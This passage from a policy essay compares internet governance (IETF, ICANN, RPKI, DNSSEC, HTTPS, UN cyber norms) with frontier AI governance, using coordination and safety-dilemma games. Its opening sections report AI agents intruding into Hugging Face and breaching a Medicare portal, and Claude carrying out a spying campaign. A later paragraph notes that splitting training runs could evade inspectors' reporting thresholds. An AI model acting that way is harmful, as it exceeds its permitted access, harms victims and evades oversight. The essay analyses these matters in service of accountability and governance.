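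Amodei's point about the final decision offers limited reassurance, because a person who approves a recommendation without time to check it adds little oversight. More than 1,000 targets in 24 hours is over 40 an hour, but many people may have worked in parallel, so the rate doesn't show how long anyone spent on a target. Amodei also didn't know about Claude's role, which is significant because a developer normally has records of how its hosted model is used. A military customer, however, may have good reasons to keep those records to itself.

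### Whether AI makes attribution harder

Harm caused by an open-weight model is harder to attribute than ordinary hacking, because the software can do work that once needed skilled people, and those people left clues. Harm caused through a hosted model is often no harder to attribute, and can be easier, because the company running the model can keep records that help identify who used it and how. Anthropic, for example, was able to estimate how much of a spying campaign Claude had carried out, which no earlier investigator could have done for a human team.

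An AI developer decides who sees the records of what its models did, and that matters most when the developer itself was running them. In the days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face intrusion, other AI executives publicly pressed it for details. Fortune (2026) reported that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, dodged journalists' questions because the investigation was still going on. OpenAI later published a long technical report. It also hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate its findings and brought in two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to assess the models' behaviour independently. This is better than an unchecked account, though OpenAI still chose the reviewers.

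Johnson (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* that California's lawsuit accuses OpenAI of stonewalling state investigations. No court has ruled on this accusation yet. The attorneys general had reason to start by asking OpenAI to preserve its records, because a developer that deletes its logs may destroy the only full account of what its agent did.

The known cases are also a poor guide to how often investigators find the source of AI harm, because they became public only when a victim noticed something or a developer searched its records and told someone. A breach that no victim notices and no developer looks for is not counted. OpenAI deserves some credit for reporting the Medicare breach, which might otherwise have stayed secret. A legal duty to report would make disclosure depend less on goodwill, but someone outside the company also needs the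 power to inspect its records. Services Australia could confirm for itself that its portal had a vulnerability, but to find out what the agent had done there almost three months earlier, it had to rely on whatever remained in its own logs, OpenAI's word, and an offer of "supporting evidence".

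## Why internet standards are followed without enforcement

A legal duty on developers to keep logs or report incidents would need someone to enforce it. Internet engineers have managed mostly without enforcement for forty years. The IETF does not check whether anyone follows its standards, but rival companies still build them into almost every phone, server and router. *A Mission Statement for the IETF* (Alvestrand, 2004) describes a standard as an agreement that if you want to do a certain thing, "this is the description of how to do it".

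### From draft to standard

Suppose an engineer has thought of a better way for mail servers to compress messages. Salz and Bradner (2026), in *The Internet Standards Process*, a draft revision of rules that date from 1996, set out roughly the following route:

1. The engineer posts an Internet-Draft. Anyone can do this, and the draft has no official standing. It expires if nobody changes it for six months.
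2. A working group takes up the draft and revises it, mostly on a public mailing list.
3. When the group's chair finds rough consensus, the group sends the draft to a committee of senior IETF engineers, the Internet Engineering Steering Group.
4. The committee announces a Last Call of at least two weeks and accepts comments from anyone.
5. If the committee approves, the document joins the numbered series of Requests for Comments (RFCs) as a Proposed Standard.
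6. After at least six months, it can become a full Internet Standard. By then, at least two independently written versions must work together and be in wide use.

People who think an IETF working group has made a technical mistake or ignored their views can appeal at several levels. Many companies build a protocol into their products while it is still a Proposed Standard or even a draft.

The third step is unusual because the chair should look for unanswered objections instead of counting supporters, as Resnick (2014) explains in *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF*. Suppose a hundred people want to publish a protocol and five object that it will congest the network. If nobody answers the five, there is no consensus. Now suppose the group has considered and rejected an engineer's algorithm, and the engineer recruits a hundred colleagues, some from the sales department, to write in support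 of it. If the chair asks whether they have anything new to add and they don't reply, the chair may find rough consensus against all hundred of them.

Voting would also be impractical for the IETF because it has no members, so nobody could say who was entitled to vote. When a chair asks a room to hum for or against a proposal, the hum is only meant to show where to start the discussion.

This rule protects a minority with a good argument without giving anyone a veto, but it relies on a trusted chair and on objections that engineers can check. Engineers can test whether a protocol congests a network. A chair would have much more trouble deciding whether the group had answered an objection that a protocol was unfair to poor countries.

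### A game with matching choices

IETF approval doesn't explain why anyone adopts a standard, but game theory offers a simple explanation. Two companies run mail servers, and each has to choose between formats A and B. If they choose the same format, their customers can write to each other and each company gains 3. If they choose differently, the mail doesn't arrive and each gains 0. The first number in each cell is the first company's gain.

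| | Second company uses A | Second company uses B |
|---|---|---|
| First company uses A | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| First company uses B | 0, 0 | 3, 3 |

Once both companies use standard A, a company that switches to B on its own has its payoff drop from 3 to 0, even if nobody fines it or notices. This is a coordination problem, and the political scientist Stein (1982), in *Coordination and collaboration*, described its solutions as self-enforcing. In his strict sense of the term, the loss must be immediate and must come from the departure itself, not from other people's response to it.

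Companies can still disagree about which format to adopt. If the first company has already written software for A, it might gain 4 if both use A and 3 if both use B, while the second company gains 3 and 4 respectively. Each will argue for its own format, but would rather accept the other's than end up with incompatible ones. The IETF gives them a place to negotiate.

Other agreements are harder to keep. Suppose two networks each decide whether to pay to stop attacks by their own customers on the other. If both pay, each gets 3, and if neither pays, each gets 1. If only one pays, it gets 0 and the other gets 4. Each network does better by not paying, whatever the other does (4 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), so both end up with 1. This is the prisoners' dilemma. Stein argued that agreements to escape it need some way to watch for cheating and ensure compliance.

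Snidal (1985), in *Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma*, objected to scholars who treated the prisoners' dilemma as the model for all cooperation. He showed that an institution's stability and ability to adapt depend on which of the two games it deals with. Coordination isn't the model for all cooperation either, so the IETF's success at getting mail servers to follow the same standards is no evidence that it could get rivals to accept a costly restriction, as some proposals for AI would require.

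Self-enforcement also keeps old standards in place when people would like to replace them. Even if an improved B would give both companies 5, a company that moved to it alone would still fall to 0. Engineers therefore usually design improvements to work alongside the old system, so that early adopters lose nothing. But then those who never adopt the improvement lose nothing either, so they are no longer under pressure to match the others. Several of the internet's security standards have had this problem.

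### Why ICANN's root has no serious rival

ICANN's authority also comes from everyone making the same choice, in this case to use a single list called the root. This short file lists the operators of top-level domains such as .com and .fr. When someone types a web address, their computer normally relies on a resolver, a server that looks up where the site is. The resolver may start at the root, and the operators listed there can then direct it to the right place for a particular name.

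Anyone can set up another DNS root, and private networks run their own naming systems. The Internet Architecture Board's *IAB Technical Comment on the Unique DNS Root* (2000) explains why the public internet needs a single root. With competing roots, two people who clicked the same link could reach different sites. A resolver operator that chose a rival root would mainly inconvenience its own users.

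ICANN has more direct power than the IETF, because it signs contracts with the companies that run domains such as .com and can refuse to approve technical changes. It would lose most of that power if people stopped using its root.

For its first 18 years, ICANN managed the root under a contract with the US Commerce Department. Verisign, the company that maintains the root file, needed the department's approval for every change. Other governments disliked this arrangement. According to APNIC Blog's *Internet governance in 2023* (2023), the arrangement became a major dispute at the UN information society summits of 2003 and 2005, where the United States refused to consider giving up its role. The summits put off the decision and created the Internet Governance Forum.

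The United States announced in March 2014 that it would withdraw. Georgia Tech's *How a Decades-Old Tech Battle Remains as Relevant Today as Ever*, an article about internet governance scholar Milton Mueller's work, connects the decision to international pressure after Edward Snowden disclosed US surveillance. American critics feared that authoritarian governments would take over. Four US states sued to stop the transfer, but a federal judge in Texas refused to block it.

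The contract expired on 1 October 2016. The *Quarterly Report on the Transition of the Stewardship* (2016) from NTIA, the Commerce Department agency in charge, records that Verisign stopped needing authorisation on 20 October. This was the only operational change, which ICANN and Verisign had tested for 90 days beforehand. Nobody abandoned the root when the US government stopped overseeing it, which suggests that people had stayed for reasons other than American authority. The handover may have kept some governments from leaving. ICANN is still an American corporation subject to American law, which Mueller counts among its remaining weaknesses.

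ICANN faced a harder test in 2022. Days after Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine asked it to revoke Russian country domains such as .ru, arrange for their security certificates to be revoked, and shut down root servers in Russia. ICANN refused. OnlineDomain's *Ukraine asks ICANN for sanctions targeting Russia, ICANN refuses* (2022) reproduces the letter in which ICANN's chief executive, Göran Marby, wrote that it had "no sanction-levying authority". TechRadar's *ICANN rejects call to remove Russian domains from the Internet* quotes another passage, where Marby wrote that no one actor could control the internet or shut it down.

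That is true of the internet as a whole, and ICANN does not issue security certificates. But it does manage the contents of the root, so it probably had the technical ability to remove .ru. ICANN was still sensible to refuse. A 2019 Russian law provided for a national domain name system, and Russian networks could have switched to their own copy of the root. Other governments that feared removal would have had a reason to prepare copies too. ICANN's power to exclude a country depends on everyone using its root, and exercising that power would give people a reason to stop using it.

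Companies further down the chain were freer to act. Murphy (2022) reported that several domain name sellers, including GoDaddy and Namecheap, had in effect imposed commercial sanctions on Russia. Current and former ICANN directors were among 36 technology policy veterans who backed a list of sanctioned domains and addresses that networks could choose to block.

### Standards that cost the adopter and benefit others

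Security standards are a good test of how far voluntary adoption can go, because the adopter does the work and much of the benefit goes to others. The figures below for registering routes come from *Routing Security Update* (Gorman, 2026), those for filtering from *Routing security in APAC* (APNIC Blog, 2026), and those for DNSSEC from *Towards an industry best practice for DNSSEC automation* (APNIC Blog, 2026). Google publishes the HTTPS figure, which has changed little since about 2020.

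| Standard | Who does the work | Who mainly benefits | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPKI: registering routes | The holder of the addresses | The holder, and people trying to reach it | 62% to 66% of routes (April 2026) |
| RPKI: filtering false routes | Each network | Its customers, and the networks whose addresses others falsely claim | From 22% in Indonesia to 65% in Myanmar |
| DNSSEC: signing a domain | The domain's owner | Visitors | 7% of domains (2025) |
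| DNSSEC: checking signatures | The resolver's operator | Its users | 36% (2025) |
| HTTPS | The website's owner | Visitors | 95% to 99% of pages opened in Chrome |

RPKI (Resource Public Key Infrastructure) deals with a weakness in internet routing. Each network announces which addresses it can reach, and neighbouring networks mostly accept these announcements without checking them. In 2008 a Pakistani telecom company that wanted to block YouTube at home announced YouTube's addresses as its own, and much of the world lost the site for about two hours. With RPKI, an address holder publishes a signed record of which network may announce its addresses, and other networks can reject announcements that contradict the record.

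Networks tend to register their own routes before they filter routes from others. Registering takes little effort, carries little risk and protects the network's own addresses. Filtering mostly protects others, and a mistake can cut customers off from legitimate sites, so operators often put it off, according to APNIC Blog. Even registration was slow. The IETF published the basic design in 2012. *RPKI ROV Deployment Reaches Major Milestone* (Madory and Snijders, 2024) reports that registered routes first became a majority on 1 May 2024, for the older and more common type of internet address. *RPKI's 2025 year in review* (APNIC Blog, 2026) reports that a newer record, which helps networks check more of the path that traffic takes, covered only about 0.5% of networks in early 2026.

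Progress has been faster where a few large organisations could decide for many others. Kentik, a network monitoring company, found that Chinese networks registered the vast majority of their routes within weeks. State-owned carriers dominate the Chinese internet, so this probably took only a few decisions. IPinfo's *RPKI Adoption Is Accelerating* reports that Sparkle, one of the large carriers that connect other networks, began rejecting false routes in February 2026, as Deutsche Telekom and Bell Canada already did. When such a large carrier rejects false routes, they reach fewer people, and registering becomes more worthwhile. But a carrier normally rejects only routes that contradict a record, so a network that never registers can still get its traffic through.

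DNSSEC (Domain Name System Security Extensions) adds digital signatures to the answers resolvers receive, so an attacker can't send visitors to an impostor's server by forging an answer. The root zone's managers began signing it in 2010, and most top-level domains followed.

 

Few owners of ordinary domains have signed them with DNSSEC. An unsigned domain works without it, while a signed one needs regular maintenance. CircleID's *DNSSEC Doesn’t Need a Better Story* explains that the owner must replace the signing keys from time to time, and that one of those replacements also requires an update at the registry above. If the owner gets the timing wrong, the domain becomes unreachable for everyone whose resolver checks signatures, so a mistake affects more people as more resolvers check. HTTPS has also reduced the benefit of signing, because a browser will usually warn a visitor who lands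 on an impostor's server.

The same article surveyed 905 domains in August 2026 and found that technical skill was not the deciding factor. The largest cloud companies had signed only 20.4% of their domains, compared with 33.8% for governments outside the United States and 2.9% for sports brands. The author picked prominent organisations, so the percentages are weak evidence about domains in general.

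Some pressure even gives domain owners a reason not to sign their domains, because it penalises those who sign incorrectly but not those who never sign. Since 3 March 2026, according to Realtime Register's *DigiCert DNSSEC validation update start date postponed to 3 March 2026*, the certificate company DigiCert has refused to issue a certificate when a domain's DNSSEC check fails. Automation would help more. Registries in Switzerland, Sweden and several other countries already update the necessary records automatically, and the IETF published guidelines for doing so in 2026. But .com, which has 42% of the world's domains, can't automate these updates without ICANN's approval.

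HTTPS, which encrypts the connection between a browser and a website, began with a similar problem. A site needed a certificate, which usually cost money and took some effort to install, and the owner of a small shop saw little return. From 2015, the non-profit Let's Encrypt issued certificates free and automatically. Browser makers also began to penalise sites without HTTPS. Chrome marked unencrypted pages that asked for passwords or card numbers as "Not secure" in 2017, and all unencrypted pages in July 2018.

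Suppose that encrypting a shop's website takes effort and brings no benefit the owner can see. The owner won't bother. But if a browser warning would drive away enough customers to outweigh that effort, the owner will encrypt the site, and a free certificate makes the decision easier. The shop can't avoid the warning by changing suppliers, because its customers choose the browser.

Chrome's warnings were only part of the reason websites adopted HTTPS. More than two-thirds of Chrome's traffic already used it when Google announced the 2018 change, and free certificates became available in the same period. Google was probably able to warn users about every unencrypted page only because most popular sites had already switched. A browser that did this in 2010 would have annoyed its users and lost them to a competitor.

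The HTTPS and DNSSEC figures also measure different things. Google counts page visits, so popular sites carry more weight, while the 7% for DNSSEC is a share of domains, all weighted equally. But the gap remains when DNSSEC is measured by traffic. TechnologyChecker's *DNSSEC Adoption Q3 2026* (2026) reports that only about 10% of the queries that reached Cloudflare's public resolver in September 2026 were for signed domains.

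### The conditions for voluntary adoption

This record suggests four conditions:

- Participants need their systems to work together, so that anyone who departs from the standard loses by it at once.
- They depend on a shared resource that has to be unique, such as the root, and would lose by setting up their own.
- The technical knowledge is openly available, so that outsiders can find flaws and competitors can build compatible products.
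- Adoption costs each participant little, or a few gatekeepers are willing to insist on it.

Mail formats meet the first condition and domain names meet the second. Either condition is enough to keep people using a common choice once they have made it. Openness matters more while they are still choosing. The five engineers who worry about congestion can object only if they can read the design, and the IETF can ask for two independent implementations only if a second company has enough information to write one.

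The fourth condition determines whether people follow a standard when the system works just as well for those who ignore it. Low cost was enough to get most routes registered, though it took more than a decade. HTTPS had both cheap certificates and gatekeepers, the browser makers that nearly every website depended on. For most domains, DNSSEC has had neither low cost nor a gatekeeper. A gatekeeper also has to want the result. Google wanted an encrypted web partly because people who trust websites use them more and see more of its advertising. No one could have made Google issue warnings about unencrypted sites if they had hurt its business.

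## Which technical bodies frontier AI has, and what they lack

Frontier models meet none of these four conditions, although the software that connects them to other systems meets some.

A mail server is useless if it can't exchange messages with other servers, but a model writes code just as well even if its developer has never agreed on anything with a rival. If one company adopts a strict test for dangerous biological skills and another doesn't, customers of both will notice no difference.

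Frontier models also share nothing like ICANN's root. On CircleID, Mok observes that people associate internet sovereignty with shutdowns and fragmentation, while most countries see AI sovereignty as a good way to protect their autonomy, languages and cultures. Many governments therefore want separate systems. Tatipamula and Cerf propose neutral registries of models and agents, which could help investigators trace an agent, but a model would run just as well without being registered.

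AI companies keep most of the key knowledge about frontier models secret. *Understanding Global AI Governance Through a Three-Layer Framework* (Sabbah and Uziel, 2026) contrasts the internet's open protocols with the equivalent layer of AI, where a few companies' proprietary models dominate. Open-weight models are only a partial remedy, because a developer can publish the parameters but withhold the training data and methods. Outside engineers can test an internet protocol themselves, but they usually can't check whether a company tested its model properly.

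Finally, safety work costs the developer money, but much of the benefit goes to people who never use its model. Testing takes staff and computing power, and it can delay a release while a competitor wins customers.

### A game that rewards carelessness

Suppose two developers are about to release competing models. Each can take care, by spending some months on testing and repairs, or skip that work. The first number in each cell is the first developer's gain.

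| | Second developer takes care | Second developer is careless |
|---|---|---|
| First developer takes care | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| First developer is careless | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

This safety dilemma has the same payoffs as the prisoners' dilemma between two networks. Each developer does better by being careless, whatever the other does, so both end up with 1, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both were careful. A developer that stops being careful while the other stays careful raises its payoff from 3 to 4, whereas in the mail-format game a company that abandoned the common choice saw its payoff fall from 3 to 0.

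A large enough penalty makes taking care the better choice. If a careless developer loses an amount *p*, it gets 4 − *p* against a careful rival and 1 − *p* against a careless one. A careful developer still gets 3 and 0, so taking care is better in both cases once *p* is greater than 1. If a careless developer has only a one in four chance of being caught, the penalty has to be greater than 4.

These assumed payoffs don't fit all safety work. Customers prefer models that follow instructions and keep data private, so developers have a commercial reason to work on both. Lawsuits such as those over the Hugging Face intrusion also make carelessness more expensive. The game fits best where customers wouldn't notice whether a developer had done the work, as with tests for rare but catastrophic misuse.

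The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) applies similar reasoning to a pause in development. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that having the option to slow or pause frontier AI would be good for the world, and promised research on the systems a credible pause would need. The project, a research and advocacy group that Milton Mueller runs at Georgia Tech, replied that every state and company would have a strong incentive to defect, and that complying governments could not force a large power to stop even if they could reliably detect cheating. The group had earlier promoted a neutral international body for attributing cyberattacks, and had learned that designing such a body was easier than getting rival states to commit to it.

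### Who sits where

Several bodies already do technical work on AI. They differ most in what happens to a company that ignores them.

| Body | Who takes part | What it decides | If a company ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic AI Foundation | More than 250 members, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Huawei | How agents connect to tools and to each other | Its products need custom-built connections |
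| IETF group on AI preferences | Anyone | How a website states whether AI companies may use its content | Nothing technical, though some countries' laws may apply |
| ISO/IEC committee on AI | National standards bodies, which often send experts from companies | International standards on vocabulary, risk and management | It has no certificate to show customers who want one |
| European committee on AI (CEN-CENELEC) | European national standards bodies and their experts | Standards that help companies show they comply with the EU's AI Act | It must show compliance some other way |
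| Frontier Model Forum | Large developers, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI | Shared good practice, and what members tell each other about threats | The forum has no power to punish it |
| Network of government AI institutes | Public bodies from countries such as Britain, Japan and the United States | Common methods for testing models | The network cannot punish it, though a member government might |
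| METR and other independent evaluators | Their own researchers | How they test models and what they conclude | It may face public criticism |

### Where standards moved and where they stalled

The agent protocols have spread quickly. In November 2024 Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way for AI products to use outside tools and data. Connecting ten AI products to a hundred tools could take up to 1,000 custom connections, but a common protocol reduces this to 110 implementations, one for each product and tool. A year after the release, the Agentic AI Foundation (2025) counted more than 10,000 published MCP servers, the programs that offer tools or data to a model. By then ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot all supported MCP, even though a competitor had written it. Anthropic transferred the protocol to the foundation in December 2025.

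Google launched a second protocol, Agent2Agent (A2A), in April 2025. An agent publishes a card describing what it can do and how to reach it, and other agents read the card and send it tasks. IBM merged its own protocol into A2A in August 2025, as expected in a coordination game where each company prefers its own format but would rather share one than be incompatible. Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) reports that Huawei uses A2A to connect its phone assistant to other apps, and that Tencent's WeChat is among the first major apps to work with it. The foundation has an interest in making its protocols look popular. Still, Huawei's adoption of a protocol that came from Google, despite heavy US trade restrictions on Huawei, shows how far the need to connect can override rivalry.

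Customers created much of the pressure for interoperability. Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) quotes Rao Surapaneni, a Google Cloud executive, explaining that A2A originated because customers were using agents from several suppliers and needed them to work together.

The protocols also include some security. Version 1.0 of A2A, released in March 2026, added signed cards, so a shop can protect itself by checking which company issued the card of an agent that wants to buy something. But a valid signature doesn't mean the agent is safe. A large platform could turn away agents whose developers had not passed a safety test, much as browsers warned people about unencrypted websites, but it would lose business.

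The IETF has had more trouble with AI crawlers, the programs that collect web pages for AI companies. In January 2025 it set up a group to write a standard way for publishers to state how AI companies may use their content. According to the group's page, IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)*, technical enforcement and the auditing of AI training are outside its task. Even so, it could not agree on the words:

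- **June 2025:** The group reported that it was nearly finished.
- **September 2025:** It issued a last call for comments, and IETF's *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025) admits that the response "was not one we anticipated". The deadline moved from August 2025 to August 2026.
- **March 2026:** By the account in the IETF minutes, the group had taken many of the contentious terms out. It made progress at its interim meetings but little between them.
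- **August 2026:** The new draft opened with a warning that its contents did not reflect consensus.

One dispute was over a broad category for content that a model uses while running rather than in training. Open Future (2026), which employs one of the draft's two editors, describes two positions that "proved to be irreconcilable". The editors kept the category at first, but the August draft defines only training and search. A site could declare "train-ai=n, search=y" to refuse training and allow search. *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026) states that whoever receives this declaration can choose whether to follow it.

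A crawler that ignores the declaration still gets the page, so there is no technical incentive to comply. A strict vocabulary would benefit publishers, while most of the burden would fall on AI companies. The comparison with MCP isn't perfect, because the crawling dispute also involves copyright and large sums of money, and the IETF let both sides take part. The law may eventually create an incentive to comply. EU copyright rules already let publishers refuse some kinds of data mining in a machine-readable form, and a court could treat the declaration as such a refusal.

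### Standards for safety

Safety standards exist too, but they mostly describe how a company should organise its work. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, requires a company to set policies, assess risks, assign responsibility and review the results. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had been certified. A company can meet the standard and still release a very dangerous model, because it sets no limit on a model's capabilities.

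The European committee has more leverage because a company that follows its standards can benefit from a legal presumption that it complies with the matching parts of the AI Act. In 2023 the European Commission asked for the standards by April 2025, but the committee missed that date. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk uses, partly because the standards weren't ready.

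Those standards mainly concern uses such as hiring and medical devices. In July 2025 the Commission published a separate code of practice for the most capable general-purpose models. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it and Meta refused, but the law binds Meta anyway. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover, which is the closest any arrangement described here comes to the penalty in the game. But the code lets each developer decide which risks are acceptable.

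The Frontier Model Forum, founded in July 2023, includes the right companies for a quick agreement. In 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Sharing helps all of them and requires little of each, so it resembles the coordination game more than the safety dilemma. The forum has not set a common level of danger at which every member must stop.

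Government institutes and independent evaluators can provide a credible outside opinion, which the forum's members cannot easily give one another. The British institute's test of Mythos Preview was much more informative than Anthropic's word alone. But evaluators outside government depend on the developer for access, as METR did when OpenAI asked it to examine the Hugging Face incident. Most government testing has also relied on voluntary agreements.

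The US government has begun work on its own threshold. According to the Internet Governance Project, a June 2026 executive order told agencies to develop a classified benchmark for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models". Under the voluntary scheme, developers of these models could give the government up to 30 days of confidential access before releasing them to other trusted partners. An earlier proposal suggested 90 days. Outside engineers cannot check a classified test for mistakes as they can an IETF draft. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a published test for dangerous skills could help people train for them, but it prevents the outside review that helped make internet standards good.

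### Chips as a chokepoint

Advanced chips are the closest thing frontier AI has to a root. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of them. Nvidia designs most of these chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of them, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest features. Nvidia alone could not cut off every developer, though, because Google designs its own chips and, as Sabbah and Uziel note, gives Anthropic access to them.

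Chip manufacturing is a stronger chokepoint than ICANN's root file because nobody can copy a chip factory as quickly as Russia could copy the file, which would take an afternoon. But it gives less control over later use, since a chip normally keeps working after it is sold, whatever its owner does with it, whereas internet users keep going back to the root.

Restricting chips also affects who can train a model, but not how carefully they do it. To encourage care, chip makers or cloud companies would have to sell only to developers that agreed to certain tests. Google had a commercial interest in an encrypted web, but Nvidia earns more by selling to more customers. A government would probably have to require sellers to impose this condition, and governments have so far used chip controls mainly against rival countries.

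Excluding a country gives it a reason to build a substitute, as removing Russia's domains from ICANN's system would have done. Mueller says in an interview with Hendrix (2025), *What the History of Internet Governance Tells Us About the Future*, that shutting China out encourages it to become self-reliant. Building a substitute takes years, so chip controls can still delay China.

Changes in training may also weaken the chokepoint. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) describes methods that need less communication between machines. A developer could split the work among several data centres, or volunteers could contribute their own computers. Training runs would then be harder for inspectors to detect and shut down, and a developer could divide a run so that each part fell below a reporting threshold. For now, the largest runs depend on enormous sites, which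 makes chips useful for finding frontier developers. Chips are much less useful for controlling copies of a finished model, because running a model takes far fewer of them than training it.

### An IETF for AI, no regime, or a regulator

Tatipamula and Cerf's case for an "IETF for AI" is strongest where companies need their products to connect. Their Communications of the ACM post argues that the internet's protocols beat a more elaborate rival because they were light, practical and easy to deploy, and new networks could join without a redesign of the whole system. They want AI to have similar layers with stable interfaces, so that engineers can replace a model without rebuilding everything around it. The Agentic AI Foundation now does much of this work, but companies join it as platinum, gold or silver members, while the IETF is open to anyone. Even an improved version of the foundation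 could not make a developer delay a dangerous model.

Mueller thinks that the whole search for an AI regime is a mistake. Mueller, in *It’s Just Distributed Computing*, argues roughly as follows:

1. "AI" is a label for many different applications of machine learning, all of which run on a worldwide system of data, computing power, networks and software.
2. Large-scale machine learning has been part of that system since the rise of the internet, and earlier applications raised the same policy concerns.
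3. To control AI capabilities in general, a government would have to control all four parts of the system. That would mean "total control of distributed computing".
4. Governments should therefore regulate particular applications.

Mueller (2024), in *Rethinking AI Governance*, adds that such control would greatly reduce free expression, competition and room to experiment. This is a serious objection to sweeping proposals. Existing law can also often deal with specific applications. For example, a regulator can enforce lending law against a bank whose software discriminates against borrowers without needing a theory of AI. Mueller also denies that AI is an existential threat, so he has less reason than many advocates of regulation to accept those losses.

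The argument is weaker when the harm comes before any application exists. The weaknesses in cryptography and the intrusion at Hugging Face both came from developers' own work with unreleased models. A rule about hiring or banking software would not have applied to either. The third step also seems too strong. The government doesn't have to control every computer to inspect half a dozen companies, at least while only a few can train the most capable models. Mueller could reply that open-weight models catch up within months, and he told Hendrix that banning DeepSeek's open models from a country would not stop people copying them. The value of inspection therefore depends largely on how useful those months are.

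Mueller has no finished alternative for hard cases. In the same interview, he said a better balance between markets and regulation would not come from the nation-state, and that neither an agreement among states nor private multi-stakeholder institutions seemed able to provide firm rules.

The safety dilemma helps explain why some companies ask for regulation. InterMedia's *Countries and companies looking for global AI governance as US reaffirms opposition* reports that Altman called for "urgent regulation" at the AI summit in New Delhi. A rule that makes every developer take care raises each one's payoff from 1 to 3, which none can achieve alone. A large company may also favor rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow, so its request doesn't prove good intentions.

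Government pressure can work quickly. The US government restricted access to Anthropic's newest models on 12 June 2026, and the two sides reached terms and the restriction was lifted within 18 days. AEI's *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards and releases, and report malicious activity. This was a deal with one company under threat, and the published terms are vague. A regulator acting under a statute would have to apply the same rule to Anthropic's competitors and defend it in court.

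Some people argue that this machinery is unnecessary because a handful of developers could settle safety standards in weeks if they chose. They are right that developers can move quickly. MCP went from one company's project to a jointly governed standard in 13 months, and six companies have signed the White House accord. Repetition also makes cooperation easier. Suppose the two developers face the same choice with every generation of models, and each takes care until the other is careless, then never again. A developer that breaks the agreement gets 4 once and 1 in every later round, while one that keeps it gets 3 in every round. A developer does at least as well by keeping the agreement if each round counts for at least a third as much as the one before.

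That condition is easy to meet, but the calculation assumes that each developer can see whether the other took care, and developers can't inspect one another's unreleased models. It also assumes later rounds, and a company that expects the next model to win the race outright has little to fear from retaliation. A new competitor, or a Chinese developer of open-weight models, might never join. Competition law is another obstacle, because rivals that agree to delay their products can look like a cartel. A government could exempt narrow safety agreements from competition law and give an outside evaluator the right to inspect every company that signed one.

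## How fast UN consensus moves, and how fast frontier AI moves

A handful of frontier developers could settle a safety rule in weeks if they trusted one another. Governments agreed on the eleven UN cyber norms 17 years after the first proposal for talks, and they have not added a norm in the 11 years since. Whether talks on AI would be as slow depends on what caused the delay.

### How one state can block a text

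The UN General Assembly can settle most matters by a majority vote. The GGEs and the OEWG worked by consensus, as the Global Mechanism does now. Under that rule, the chair can declare a text agreed only if no state objects. Nobody has to vote for it, and a state that dislikes a paragraph may stay silent and record its reservations afterwards. But if a state objects, the chair has to change the text or finish without an agreed one. Unlike an IETF chair, the chair of a UN cyber group can't set aside an objection, however weak.

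If each state has a 99% chance of accepting a text, independently of the others, the chance that *n* states all accept it is 0.99^*n*. That is about 78% for the 25 states in the last GGE and about 14% for all 193 UN members. For even odds that all 193 accept, each would have to be 99.6% likely to do so.

The record doesn't fit this pattern. The two GGEs that failed had 15 and 25 members, while both OEWGs, which were open to all states, agreed on final reports. One reason is that many states follow their allies rather than deciding independently. More importantly, the chair revises the draft, removing whatever some state can't accept until nobody objects, so the consensus rule more often produces a thin text than no text.

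*The Evolution of the UN Group of Governmental Experts on Cyber Issues* (Tiirmaa-Klaar, 2021), written by Estonia's expert on the last GGE, shows how slowly UN consensus can move. The 2015 GGE report lists the principles of humanity, necessity, proportionality and distinction, which come from international humanitarian law, the law on conduct in war. But the report doesn't name that law, because one expert argued that naming it would legitimise the military use of cyberspace. Most observers saw no such connection. The last GGE named the law in 2021, six years later.

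Negotiators can drop whole subjects in the same way. According to RUSI, they routinely left out espionage and covered offensive operations only in general terms, because the major cyber powers didn't want to discuss either. This made agreement possible, but it left the biggest threats to peace in cyberspace largely unaddressed.

### The record since 1998

| Period | Forum | Result |
|---|---|---|
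| 1998 | General Assembly | A first resolution, proposed by Russia, invites states to share their views |
| 2004–05 | First GGE | No report |
| 2009–10 | Second GGE | A short report recommending more dialogue and confidence-building |
| 2012–13 | Third GGE | Agreement that international law, including the UN Charter, applies in cyberspace |
| 2014–15 | Fourth GGE | The eleven norms |
| 2016–17 | Fifth GGE | No report |
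| 2018 | General Assembly | Two rival resolutions split the talks into a new GGE and the first OEWG |
| 2019–21 | Sixth GGE and first OEWG | Both agree on reports, and the GGE explains the norms in detail |
| 2021–July 2025 | Second OEWG | Confirmation of the norms, and agreement to create the Global Mechanism |
| July 2026 | Global Mechanism | First substantive plenary, which adopts agendas for 2026 and 2027 |

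Very little of this time went into negotiating. The group that wrote the norms met for a total of four weeks between July 2014 and June 2015. The rest was mostly waiting. Six years passed between Russia's first proposal and the first GGE meeting, and the second group, which Russia proposed in 2006, first met three years later.

Whether GGEs reached consensus depended heavily on relations between the major powers. Tiirmaa-Klaar concludes that they succeeded when tensions were fairly low or when the powers shared an interest in agreeing, and adds that good chairs and private contacts also helped. RUSI blames the first failure on American opposition, whereas Tiirmaa-Klaar blames it on disagreement among the Security Council's permanent members and a lack of wider interest. The fifth group failed partly over international law and partly because Russia's interference in the 2016 US election had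 damaged relations.

In 2018, the United States wanted another GGE and Russia wanted a group open to all states. The General Assembly decided by vote, so neither could block the other's resolution, and both passed. A majority can therefore create a forum quickly, but every state in the forum can veto its text.

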